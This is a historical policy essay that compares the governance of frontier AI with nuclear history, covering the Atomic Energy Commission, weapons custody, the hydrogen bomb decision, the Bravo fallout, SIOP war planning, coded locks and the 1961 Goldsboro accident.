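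Private companies are building frontier AI, whereas governments built the atomic bomb. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) warns that AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments and international organisations can write rules. Gibbons notes that a few chief executives decide when to release models that others might misuse on a large scale. A treaty between governments binds those executives only through each country's own laws.

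Private ownership hasn't prevented international inspection in other industries. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects commercial chemical plants, and countries that join the Chemical Weapons Convention must pass laws allowing these inspections. But in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared they would expose trade secrets, and that treaty still has no inspectors.

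Belfield also describes a less intrusive alternative, which Robert Trager and others proposed in 2023. An international organisation would certify countries, and each country would regulate its own companies. This is roughly how the International Civil Aviation Organization works, auditing how well each country supervises its airlines. Company secrets would stay within the country, but the other members would have to trust a national regulator whose work they see only indirectly.

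Either design needs a national regulator with legal powers, which the United States doesn't have. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. This seems right for inspection. Scientific panels and networks of testers don't have to wait for domestic regulation, because they can work with whatever companies volunteer. A joint project faces the hardest negotiation, because companies would have to give up the lead that makes them valuable.

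### Treaties take years

The IAEA was founded 11 years after the Acheson-Lilienthal report, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force 24 years after it. The agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it had no model agreement for full inspections until the early 1970s. AI developers, by contrast, release new models every few months. The *Foreign Affairs* essay adds that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to turn abstract fear into political will.

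Belfield proposes starting small and expanding, as the IAEA did. Shared testing and scientific assessment already exist, but inspection will be ready in time only if engineers develop the monitoring tools before governments want a treaty. If they wait for a crisis, the tools will probably come too late. A joint project would have to begin with a pilot and win over allies one by one, which looks too slow to anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

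Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that verification can't give governments a shared interest in restraint if they don't already have one. He opens with the talks on banning all nuclear tests, which by early 1963 had come down to how many inspections would take place on Soviet soil each year. The Americans wanted seven, and the Soviets would allow about three.

The two sides never closed that gap. In July 1963 they took less than two weeks to agree a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests, the only kind that seemed to need inspectors. A first AI treaty might have to make the same compromise and cover only what a rival can observe from a distance, such as the construction and electricity use of very large data centres. It would leave out what happens inside the models,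 just as the 1963 treaty allowed weapons testing to continue underground.

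## What a civilian commission did with atomic energy, 1945 to 1975

While diplomats were failing to put the atomic bomb under international control, the US Congress put atomic energy at home under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC took over from the Army on 1 January 1947 and lasted until January 1975. It developed and built the country's nuclear weapons, paid for much of its nuclear research, and later promoted and licensed nuclear power stations. The AEC is the closest precedent for giving civilians control of a dangerous and poorly understood technology, although the government owned the bombs, whereas companies own frontier AI models.

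### The two bills

In October 1945 President Truman asked Congress to pass a bill that the War Department had helped write. Its sponsors were Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, testified that the bill's sweeping powers were necessary. J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi found the bill acceptable, but many scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge thought it would keep peacetime research under military control.

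Representative Andrew May allowed one day of public hearings on the May-Johnson bill. Leo Szilard and other physicists went to Washington, won a second day, and set up a federation of scientists with a small office and one secretary. Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and in December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival one.

The dispute over the May-Johnson bill was only partly a fight between military and civilian control, though people usually remember it that way. The bill also provided for a commission, and the historian Stephanie Hinnershitz explains in the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* that its drafters intended civilians to hold the top posts. But the President could appoint officers in some circumstances. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) describes the proposed body as a mixture of military and civilian experts.

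The scientists also complained that the commission would not answer to the President, and that its secrecy rules could hide its decisions from critics. By the older meaning of civilian control, this was arguably worse than having a few officers on the board, because a commission of civilians whom no elected leader could direct would have been under less democratic control than the War Department.

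| Provision | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon's first draft, December 1945 | Final Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Part-time, with officers eligible | Full-time civilians | Five full-time civilians |
| Serving officers | Could also be administrator or deputy administrator | No liaison committee | One heads the weapons division; others sit on a liaison committee |
| Secrecy | Prison for disclosing atomic information | Basic science circulates freely | Nuclear data secret by default; death penalty possible |
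| Research | Broad, loosely defined powers over researchers | Strong emphasis on open research | Commission must support outside research, but the FBI investigates anyone who needs secret data |

Atomic Archive reports that Groves objected to the McMahon bill's weak security and to civilian custody of the weapons. He also thought part-time posts would attract more eminent commissioners. Truman (1946), in *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control*, instead wanted full-time commissioners, all of them civilians, though former officers could serve. He also wanted a guarantee that controls on information would not "stifle scientific progress".

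The scientists won the vote but didn't get much of what they wanted on secrecy. Congress dropped a section on the free circulation of basic science that had been in McMahon's first draft, according to Y-12's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed*. Suspicion of the Soviet Union was growing, and in February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. In April, a Senate committee added the liaison committee and the secrecy rules, and the House then added the FBI investigations, according to Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013).

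The scientists had protested against the prison terms in the May-Johnson bill, which ran up to five years according to the museum, or ten according to Garisto. The final Act allowed courts to impose the death penalty for passing on secret data with intent to injure the United States, if the jury recommended it.

### What Congress built

The opening section of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (U.S. Congress, 1946) calls the bomb's military significance "evident". It says that the effect of civilian atomic energy on society "cannot now be determined" and that "any legislation will necessarily be subject to revision from time to time".

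Before the AEC could license a commercial use of atomic energy, it had to report on the likely social, political, economic and international effects. Congress then had 90 days in session to respond. American AI policy has no similar requirement, since no agency licenses models and nobody has to study a model's effects on society before its release.

Congress divided the work among four bodies:

- Five commissioners ran the agency. The President appointed them with the Senate's consent, and they could hold no other job.
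- A General Advisory Committee of nine civilians gave advice on science and technology. It had to meet at least four times a year, and Oppenheimer became its first chairman.
- A Military Liaison Committee represented the armed services. The commission had to consult it on everything that the committee itself thought relevant to military uses. If the committee objected to a decision, it could appeal through the Secretary of War or the Navy to the President.
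- A Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, handled all legislation on the subject. It could summon witnesses, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed".

The Military Liaison Committee is a useful comparison for AI. Under the 1946 arrangement, civilians made the decisions about atomic energy, and the military had the right to know everything relevant and to appeal. Under the 2026 order on AI, a security agency decides which models the scheme covers, and the Commerce Department has neither right.

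The secrecy rule was just as unusual. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing their fuel, or using that fuel for power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. Such information was secret without any official having to classify it, so people came to call it "born secret". On the usual reading, the rule even covered an idea a private physicist had worked out alone.

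Secrecy made the bomb hard to plan for. In April 1947 the commissioners told Truman aloud how many atomic weapons the country had, leaving the number blank in their written report. There were about 13, none of them assembled. Wainstein, in *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, attributes the services' slow start in atomic planning partly to "widespread ignorance about atomic matters among the military because of tight civilian control". But the Army's wartime bomb project had been just as secretive, so civilians were not the only cause.

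### Who held the bombs

The commission's most tangible power was custody of the weapons, which meant physical possession but not authority to order their use. The armed forces could not drop a bomb without first getting it from the commission. Much of what follows comes from *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly top-secret study by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

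The armed services began asking for the weapons almost at once. In 1948 General Kenneth Nichols, who led the military's nuclear weapons organisation, argued that command should run "straight and clean from the Commander-in-Chief" to the units that would fight, and that crews had to handle a weapon regularly to trust it. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, refused. Norris Bradbury, director of the commission's Los Alamos laboratory, thought the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain, and wanted scientists to keep inspecting them to improve the design.

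The Soviet blockade of Berlin in June 1948 made the argument over custody of the bombs urgent. Truman sent bombers to Europe while the bombs stayed in the United States. On 21 July the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, formally asked for custody, and Truman refused. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* quotes his explanation, from Lilienthal's diary, that this was a weapon to "wipe out women and children and unarmed people, and not for military uses". Truman's formal letter gave more bureaucratic reasons, including the link between custody and weapons research.

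Civilian custody of nuclear weapons was already limited in practice. By 1950 one storage site had 11 AEC staff and about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and maintained the weapons under the commission's supervision. Because the military was already doing this work, the technical argument against military custody had largely disappeared.

The transfers began because of the Korean War. In early bombs, the nuclear core was separate from the casing and explosives. In the summer of 1950 Truman let the Air Force and Navy store bombs without their cores in Britain, on Guam and on an aircraft carrier, while the commission kept the cores in the United States. In April 1951 he approved the transfer of nine complete weapons. The White House summoned Gordon Dean, who had replaced Lilienthal, only after Truman had decided. Dean considered the transfer the end of the commission's "civilian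 responsibility over a portion of our war reserve", according to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (Belk, 1961), which passed a summary of the commission's own account to the Kennedy White House.

In September 1952 President Truman agreed in principle that the Defense Department should hold the nuclear weapons abroad, and as many at home as it needed to be ready for war. President Eisenhower then greatly expanded the policy.

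| Date | Decision or position | Finished weapons in military custody |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 to spring 1950 | The AEC holds the stockpile | None, except briefly for exercises and training |
| June 1951 | The first complete weapons go to Guam | Nine weapons |
| February 1959 | Eisenhower transfers all weapons at military bases and on ships | About 82% |
| January 1961 | Eisenhower leaves office | About 90% |
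| Fiscal year 1966 | The AEC is to keep 1,800 weapons | About 94% |
| 1967 | President Johnson transfers the rest | All |

In 1955 Eisenhower made one exception, for weapons with an explosive force above 600 kilotons, roughly 40 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. These stayed in AEC custody even at Air Force bases and on warships. The commission first sent civilian custodians, but this proved impractical at sea. From 1956 it named the commanding officers of the ships and bases as its representatives, so for three years military officers held some of the largest bombs in the world on the civilian commission's behalf.

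New technology removed most of the remaining reasons for civilian custody of nuclear weapons. Engineers sealed the core inside the weapon, so the commission could no longer hold it separately, and warheads sat on missiles that might have to launch within minutes. By 1966 the commission itself wanted to transfer the last weapons it held, which would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year.

None of these steps required a new law. The 1946 Act let the President deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he judged it necessary for national defence, and four presidents, from Truman to Johnson, used that clause until the civilian agency no longer held any weapons. An AI agency whose role depends on a presidential order or on companies' goodwill could lose it even more easily.

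Civilian control in the older sense survived. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* stresses that the armed forces could possess the weapons without having authority to use them. A 1948 policy had reserved the decision to use them for the President, although Eisenhower let some commanders do so without a new order in certain emergencies. Feaver's book *Guarding the guardians* describes the custody policy of the 1950s as a change from "assertive" to "delegative" civilian control. The President stayed in charge, but he relied more on officers to follow his instructions and less on civilians to keep the bombs from them.

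### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, several physicists and Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, urged a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Such a weapon would use an atomic explosion to start nuclear fusion, and its power had no obvious upper limit. The commission asked its General Advisory Committee for an opinion.

The committee met at the end of October under Oppenheimer. All eight members present opposed a crash programme, although they gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. They also wanted more production of ordinary atomic bombs. The ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was abroad, and had written that he deplored the prospect of such a programme but could not conclude that the country should hold back.

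Their main objection was moral. Six members, including Oppenheimer, thought the United States should never build a weapon that could kill civilians on such a scale, and that its atomic bombs would be enough to deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. If a country broke the pledge, they argued, others could probably detect its test from a distance. Such detection also made the partial test ban of 1963 possible.

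In November 1949, commissioners Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed the hydrogen bomb programme, while Strauss and Dean supported it. Truman then asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him jointly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the bomb. So did McMahon, who had written the civilian control bill and by then chaired the Joint Committee. On 31 January 1950, after a meeting of about seven minutes, Truman announced that the work would go ahead.

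The commission gave independent scientists a formal way to advise the President against building a weapon, as its founders might have hoped, and the scientists used it. A purely military organisation would have been less likely to ask them. Truman then overruled most of his civilian experts, as an elected leader is entitled to do.

But nearly all of this happened in secret. The public first heard of the proposed weapon when Senator Edwin Johnson, a sponsor of the May-Johnson bill, let it slip on television on 1 November 1949. Few people outside the government knew enough to challenge either side, and the advisers' reports stayed classified for more than two decades.

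It is hard to say whether the advisers were right. Soviet scientists were already working on hydrogen weapons. They tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in 1955, so American restraint alone might not have stopped them, but nobody offered Moscow the pledge. In 1951 American physicists found a much better design, and Oppenheimer and most of the other advisers dropped their opposition. The commission's laboratories tested a device based on that design in November 1952. The explosion was about 700 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima.

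### Fallout from the Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of about six megatons and got fifteen. They had treated one form of lithium in the fuel as nearly inert, but it added greatly to the reaction. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands to the east and exposed more than 230 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*.

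The people of Rongelap, the worst affected inhabited atoll, waited two days for evacuation. Many developed burns and lost hair. Ten days after the explosion, the commission described the test as routine and said that the evacuated people were well and had no burns. Strauss, by then its chairman, later suggested that the fishing boat must have been inside the official danger zone, although it had been outside. The boat's radio operator died in September.

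The commission did not publish a full account of the fallout until February 1955. It then disclosed that the ash had covered about 7,000 square miles so heavily that people there might have needed shelter or quick evacuation to survive. Outside scientists had already begun to work out the danger, partly from Japanese measurements of the ash on the boat.

The military shared the blame with civilians. A joint task force under an Army general conducted the test, and its leaders went ahead although the winds had become less favourable. Still, the commission's scientists made the faulty prediction, and its civilian leaders played down the result. The commission had built the bomb and also controlled much of what the public could learn about the harm, and it was in the middle of a test series it wanted to continue.

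### The Oppenheimer hearing

During the fallout dispute, the commission also held security proceedings against its best-known adviser, Robert Oppenheimer. In November 1953 William Borden, the Joint Committee's former chief of staff, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and in December the commission suspended his security clearance. The charges covered his past communist associations, a false story he had told security officers during the war, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

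A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. Oppenheimer's lawyers lacked clearances and could not see some of the evidence. The FBI was tapping Oppenheimer's telephone and passed what it learned about his defence to Strauss. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. Its majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. In June the commissioners upheld the result four to one, with Smyth dissenting. The commission's majority relied on Oppenheimer's character and associations rather than his advice on the bomb.

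Kenneth Nichols, the general who had argued for military custody in 1948, signed the charges against Oppenheimer. He had retired from the Army and become the commission's general manager, a civilian job, but he had not changed his mind about Oppenheimer or about how firmly the country should pursue nuclear weapons. A rule that bars serving officers does little to keep a military outlook out of an agency.

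In 2022 the Secretary of Energy found that the commission had broken its own rules when it revoked J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, and annulled the decision. By then it was too late to reassure other scientists. The advisory committee had been valuable because its members could give unwelcome advice, and after 1954 they had reason to wonder how doing so might harm them.

### Promoting and regulating nuclear power

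The 1946 Act made the commission responsible for both spreading the benefits of atomic energy and setting safety standards, two jobs that would later conflict. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the conflict much sharper by letting private companies own reactors. The commission now had to persuade electricity companies to build reactors and then decide whether they were safe enough.

In 1957 a study for the commission estimated that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The study called such an accident very unlikely. Congress responded by limiting the industry's liability to $560 million, so that companies would keep building. The commission had the study updated for larger reactors in the mid-1960s, and the possible damage was much worse. It did not release that work until 1973.

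Outsiders gradually forced changes. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had not considered the environmental effects of reactors as the law required. In 1972 the commission opened hearings on the emergency systems that are supposed to cool a reactor after a pipe breaks, and some of its own experts testified that they doubted the calculations behind its rules. The Joint Committee was by then a weak check on the commission, because many of its members were keen promoters of nuclear power.

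Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974, twenty years after giving it the jobs of both promoting and regulating private nuclear power. From January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed and inspected civilian reactors. A second agency took over research, development and nuclear weapons, and in 1977 it became part of the Department of Energy.

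### What civilian status did and did not secure

One way to judge how much civilian status mattered is to ask what would have happened if the May-Johnson bill had passed. The armed forces would probably have received the bombs a few years earlier, perhaps during the Berlin blockade. That could have mattered in a crisis, because some commanders might readily have treated them as ordinary weapons. The scientists might never have had a formal chance to argue against the hydrogen bomb, although Truman would probably have built it either way.

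I doubt the rest would have been very different. Bravo's designers would have made the same mistake about lithium, and an agency run by military officers is unlikely to have been more open about the fallout. Congress had told the civilian commission to produce weapons, promote nuclear power and keep secrets. Its staff did all three, and safety and openness suffered when they conflicted with those duties.

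The most lasting result was civilian control of nuclear weapons design. The Department of Energy is still responsible for it, decades after the military took custody of the finished bombs. Congress put the civilian role in design into law but let the President decide who had custody. For AI, this suggests that a civilian agency's legal duties deserve at least as much attention as its place in the government. If CAISI had to help American companies win a race and also judge whether their models were safe, it would have much the same conflict that Congress ended in 1974.

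## How military organisations planned nuclear war and kept weapons safe

The Atomic Energy Commission designed and built American nuclear weapons, but military officers chose the targets and gradually took custody of the bombs. The record partly supports people who don't trust a defence establishment with catastrophic risks. The officers' first joint war plan would have killed hundreds of millions of people, and in 1961 a single switch kept a hydrogen bomb from exploding in North Carolina. But admirals and generals were among the plan's harshest critics, and presidents and civilian officials approved it. No accident has caused a nuclear explosion.

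### Making the first SIOP

By the late 1950s the Air Force, the Navy and several regional commanders each had their own plans for nuclear war, which often covered the same targets. In August 1959 General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed a single target list and a single plan, which became the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). William Burr (2004) reconstructs this history from declassified papers in *The Creation of SIOP-62*. Twining wanted the attack "pre-planned for automatic execution to the maximum extent possible". He also wanted any error of judgement to be "on the safe side", which for a war planner meant causing too much destruction rather than too little.

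President Eisenhower had asked for alternatives after a secret study in November 1958 assigned one weapon to every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. The next study compared attacks on military targets, on cities and industry, and on an "optimum mix" of both, and concluded that only the mix would let the United States "prevail". According to George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, prevailing meant killing over a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million Chinese. Eisenhower worried that the mix was excessive but approved it as a basis for planning in February 1960.

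The services then fought over who would write the plan. The Air Force wanted its Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, to do it. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, pleaded with Eisenhower in August 1960 to leave the job with the Joint Chiefs, but Eisenhower refused. The new planning staff worked at SAC's headquarters in Nebraska under SAC's commander, General Thomas Power. It included officers from every service, but most came from SAC. One argument for this arrangement was SAC's computers, but the Navy later found that SAC used them for less than 5% of its targeting work.

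The staff built the plan in roughly four steps:

1. Analysts reduced about 4,100 possible targets to some 2,600 installations. They grouped neighbouring ones into "target islands", so that one aim point could cover several.
2. They applied damage criteria. Censors blacked out part of the text, but Burr thinks the planners wanted a 90% chance of severe damage to nuclear forces and of moderate damage to command centres. In urban-industrial areas they wanted a 90% chance of destroying half the industrial floor space.
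3. They assigned enough weapons to each aim point to allow for failures. The Joint Chiefs required at least a 75% chance of delivery, and the planners averaged 85%, according to Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*.
4. They wrote a timing sheet for each bomber and missile so that American weapons would not destroy one another.

The third step explains much of the plan's size. If each weapon has a 75% chance of reaching its target and failures are independent, the chance that at least one arrives is about 94% with two weapons and 98% with three. In February 1961 Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, told the new Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, that lowering the required chance of severe damage from 90% to 70% would halve the force, while raising it to 99% would double it. This follows from multiplying the chances of failure. Two independent attempts that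 each fail 10% of the time both fail 1% of the time.

Estimates of the death toll from U.S. nuclear war plans vary. The journalist Fred Kaplan found one set of figures in Navy files in 1981. The Joint Chiefs prepared another in June 1961, which appears in Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011).

| | Alert force, ready at short notice | Full force |
|---|---|---|
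| Weapons | 1,706 | 3,240 |
| Aim points | 725 | 1,060 |
| Urban-industrial aim points | 130 | About 151 |
| Kaplan's figure for Soviet and Chinese deaths | 175 million | 285 million |
| Joint Chiefs' figure for Soviet deaths | About 80 million (37%) | 108 million (given as 54%) |
| Joint Chiefs' figure for Chinese deaths | Not given | About 104 million |

The Joint Chiefs' figures contain a mistake, since 54% of the 217 million people they counted in the Soviet Union is 117 million, not 108 million. Either number gives a total well below Kaplan's. The two sets of figures may rest on different assumptions. Burr also warns that the planning staff's estimates were probably too low because the planners gave little weight to fire.

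The plan's 16 options depended on how much warning the United States had. Under the first, the alert force would launch at once, while the last allowed 28 hours to launch everything. None gave the President an easy way to fight the Soviet Union without also destroying China. In Kaplan's account, General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, asked Power what would happen if China was not in the war. Power said he hoped nobody would think of that, because it would "really screw up the plan". Shoup answered that a plan to kill millions of Chinese in a war that wasn't theirs was not a good plan. He later conceded in a memorandum that the procedures mentioned holding back some strikes, but he considered them inadequate.

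The list contained the same targets whether the United States struck first, struck on warning of a Soviet attack, or retaliated. The Joint Chiefs estimated that even a first strike would have severely damaged only about 42% of the Soviet Union's strategic attack forces, so the Soviet Union could still have devastated the United States.

### The plan's critics in the government

Eisenhower sent Kistiakowsky to SAC headquarters in November 1960 to examine the plan. Power cooperated only because the President had signed a letter giving Kistiakowsky about as much authority as the Secretary of Defense. Kistiakowsky found that the damage criteria led to overkill and created unjustified demands for more weapons. The planners had assigned up to five weapons to military targets even in a retaliatory strike, when Soviet bombers might already have left their bases. He also thought the alert force alone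 would do so much damage in a first strike that the rest might not be needed.

McNamara later asked how many weapons the planners would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The answer was three of 80 kilotons each, compared with about 22 kilotons for the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

Eisenhower said that Kistiakowsky's report "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". But Kistiakowsky had called the plan the best that could be expected in the circumstances and recommended putting it into effect. The Joint Chiefs and Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates reviewed the plan in December, and it took effect on 1 April 1961, after Eisenhower had left office.

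Senior officers made many of the same criticisms. Burke complained that planners counted a weapon that missed its target as doing no damage, even though misses would "kill a lot of Russians and Chinese". Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in the Pacific, feared that fallout would endanger American forces and friendly countries. General George Decker, the Army's chief of staff, objected that the planners had planned to use every available weapon against the enemy instead of starting from what the country needed to achieve.

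These officers also had something to gain, because the Navy was about to deploy Polaris missiles on submarines and the Air Force wanted to bring those missiles under a single strategic command. Burke privately compared the Air Force's methods in Pentagon disputes to those of the Communists. But Kistiakowsky, who had no service to defend, reached similar conclusions, so the Navy's objections are hard to dismiss as rivalry.

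Power was unimpressed by this, and only new instructions from above changed the plan. McNamara pressed for ways to attack military forces without destroying cities, and the next version, SIOP-63, had five main options. But the Joint Chiefs still required a 90% expectancy of severe damage to nuclear sites, and the planners assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area. McNamara accepted the new plan. Presidents did not get truly limited options until the late 1970s and early 1980s.

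Civilians were not always more cautious than officers. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, proposed an alternative to the SIOP. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a summary for General Maxwell Taylor, describes it as a small surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. If it had worked, the plan would probably have killed far fewer people than the SIOP, but it might also have been easier for a president to order.

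### Leaving out fire

A nuclear explosion destroys buildings through a wave of pressure, called blast, and through fires started by its heat. For decades, American planners calculated only the damage from blast. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden tries to explain how skilled professionals could leave out something so obvious for so long.

The omission was large. In *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, Burr (2004) recounts Eden's analysis of a 300-kiloton weapon exploding above the Pentagon. Within tens of minutes, fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles. Eden estimated, very conservatively in her view, that fire would double the damage from a modern weapon. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency estimated that fire damage extends two to five times as far from the explosion as blast damage, which would mean an area 4 to 25 times as large.

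Eden's explanation is that organisations develop "frames", or settled ways of defining a problem and deciding what would solve it. The blast frame grew stronger over time:

1. Air Force analysts brought an interest in blast from the bombing campaigns of the Second World War, and studies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki reinforced it.
2. By the early 1950s they had given different kinds of target "vulnerability numbers", which let them predict blast damage quite accurately.
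3. Scientists used nuclear tests to improve those predictions. Before a test in March 1953 they made a house highly fire-resistant so that they could measure the blast better.
4. As the blast data improved, fire looked even less predictable by comparison, so planners had little interest in studying it.

Secrecy protected this routine from outsiders. In a favourable review, Cunningham (2005) repeats the physicist Theodore Postol's exasperated remark that everything in the tests had burned down and the observers were worrying about whether a nail had come out of a wall.

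RAND analysts predicted in 1952 that a five-megaton bomb would start a firestorm reaching four miles from the explosion, and Burke and Kistiakowsky both raised the issue of firestorms with the planners in 1960. The planning staff replied in June 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur", and cited Nagasaki as a city that had not had one. Eden and Postol dispute the example because they think Nagasaki burned in a different pattern, with its valley acting like a fireplace.

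In 1983 the physicists Harold Brode and Richard Small argued that planners could predict fire damage as reliably as blast damage. Their work nearly made it into the war plans before Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, cancelled further research in the early 1990s. He told Eden that "fire is gravy," meaning it only added to damage the planners had already ensured.

Colley's reply makes some sense if the only question is whether a target will be destroyed, because a cautious planner may want to count only the effects he is sure of. But he will then assign more weapons than he needs, and give any president who asks too low an estimate of how many people will die.

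Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who reviewed the book in *Physics Today*, thought Eden had mistaken something specialists already knew for a concealed discovery. He accused her and Postol of having no explanation except conspiracy. But Eden argues that knowledge of fire existed and the planning routine didn't account for it, which doesn't require a conspiracy. She also applies the argument to the sinking of the Titanic and the poor fireproofing of the World Trade Center, so she doesn't treat the failing as peculiar to the military. Her argument makes the worry about starting AI oversight with a cyber benchmark more credible.

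### Authority to fire without the President

Planners also had to consider that a Soviet attack might kill the President or cut his communications, so Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. He approved instructions for using them in the air defence of American territory in the mid-1950s, broader guidelines in May 1957 and detailed instructions in late 1959. *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (National Security Archive, 1998) contains the first documentary proof of this made public.

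The commanders who could use this authority included the heads of SAC and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. According to Burr (2001), they could act if they had no time or means to reach the President and Soviet or Chinese forces had either attacked the United States with nuclear weapons or made a major assault on American forces abroad. The authority lasted only until they could restore contact. The assault on American forces did not have to be nuclear, so the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war in response to a conventional invasion.

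Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording because he feared that an officer might act through "accident or misinformation". He also wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. In practice, more officers may have known about them. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific as a RAND analyst, later wrote that Felt had given his subordinates similar authority because he was often out of contact with Washington.

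Advance authority was meant to deter the Soviet Union from trying to prevent retaliation by destroying Washington. The policy also made an unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely, and elected leaders accepted that risk. The Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports that Kennedy and Johnson appear to have continued the policy.

### Coded locks

Thousands of American nuclear weapons were in Europe, some of them on aircraft and missiles that allied forces operated. In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos, toured the bases with members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. He was alarmed to find a lone American soldier guarding nuclear-armed allied aircraft. Agnew and engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' non-nuclear parts, then promoted an electrical lock that would keep a weapon from working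 without a code. These locks became known as permissive action links.

Kennedy ordered permissive action links for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether held by American or allied forces, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). According to the National Security Archive, officials wanted to prevent an ally from seizing a weapon and a disturbed individual from firing one. In March 1963 the programme received the highest national priority.

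Many officers disliked the locks because they feared that a device might fail or that the codes might not arrive during an attack, leaving crews with weapons they couldn't use. The 1962 order did not cover SAC's bombers and missiles in the United States. *Permissive link for Minuteman* (Department of Defense, 1963) shows that the Pentagon was still waiting for a feasibility report on locks for the Minuteman missile in August 1963. Navy missile submarines had no coded locks of this kind during the Cold War because the Navy thought a submarine might be unable to receive a code when it needed one.

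Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, made the most famous claim about this resistance. He said that when the missiles got locks, SAC set every code to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch, and left them that way until 1977. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Pentagon denied this to Congress, saying nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

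Blair replied with a 1973 technical manual in which the Air Force told crews that the eight code switches would normally be at zero. This supports part of his recollection but doesn't settle the dispute, because the zeros could have been the working code or just the position of the switches when no one had entered a code. The story is a weak basis for an argument about military resistance, particularly when the delays in fitting the locks are much better documented.

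### The bombs at Goldsboro

A B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, on 24 January 1961 and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Each had an explosive force of nearly four megatons. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, describes what happened to the bomb that came closer to exploding, using a film and a safety review from Sandia:

1. The twisting aircraft pulled out a safety pin that the crew would normally have removed by a cord from the cockpit.
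2. As the bomb fell from the bay, its generator began supplying power.
3. The pressure switches, parachute, timer and batteries operated in turn.
4. When the bomb hit the ground, another switch sent the signal to fire.

The remaining barrier was a switch that the crew controlled from the cockpit. It was still on "safe", and the bomb did not explode. Sandia's engineers pointed out that similar switches had operated by accident in some 30 other incidents.

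On the second bomb, the impact turned the same kind of switch to "armed", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), but it also broke the switch's contacts. The parachute had failed, so the timer never started the high-voltage battery, and this bomb was not close to a nuclear explosion.

*H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) includes a document in which Parker Jones, the supervisor of Sandia's weapon safety department, concluded that one simple, vulnerable switch had prevented a catastrophe. A more optimistic but still reasonable view is that the weapons had several safety devices and one of them worked.

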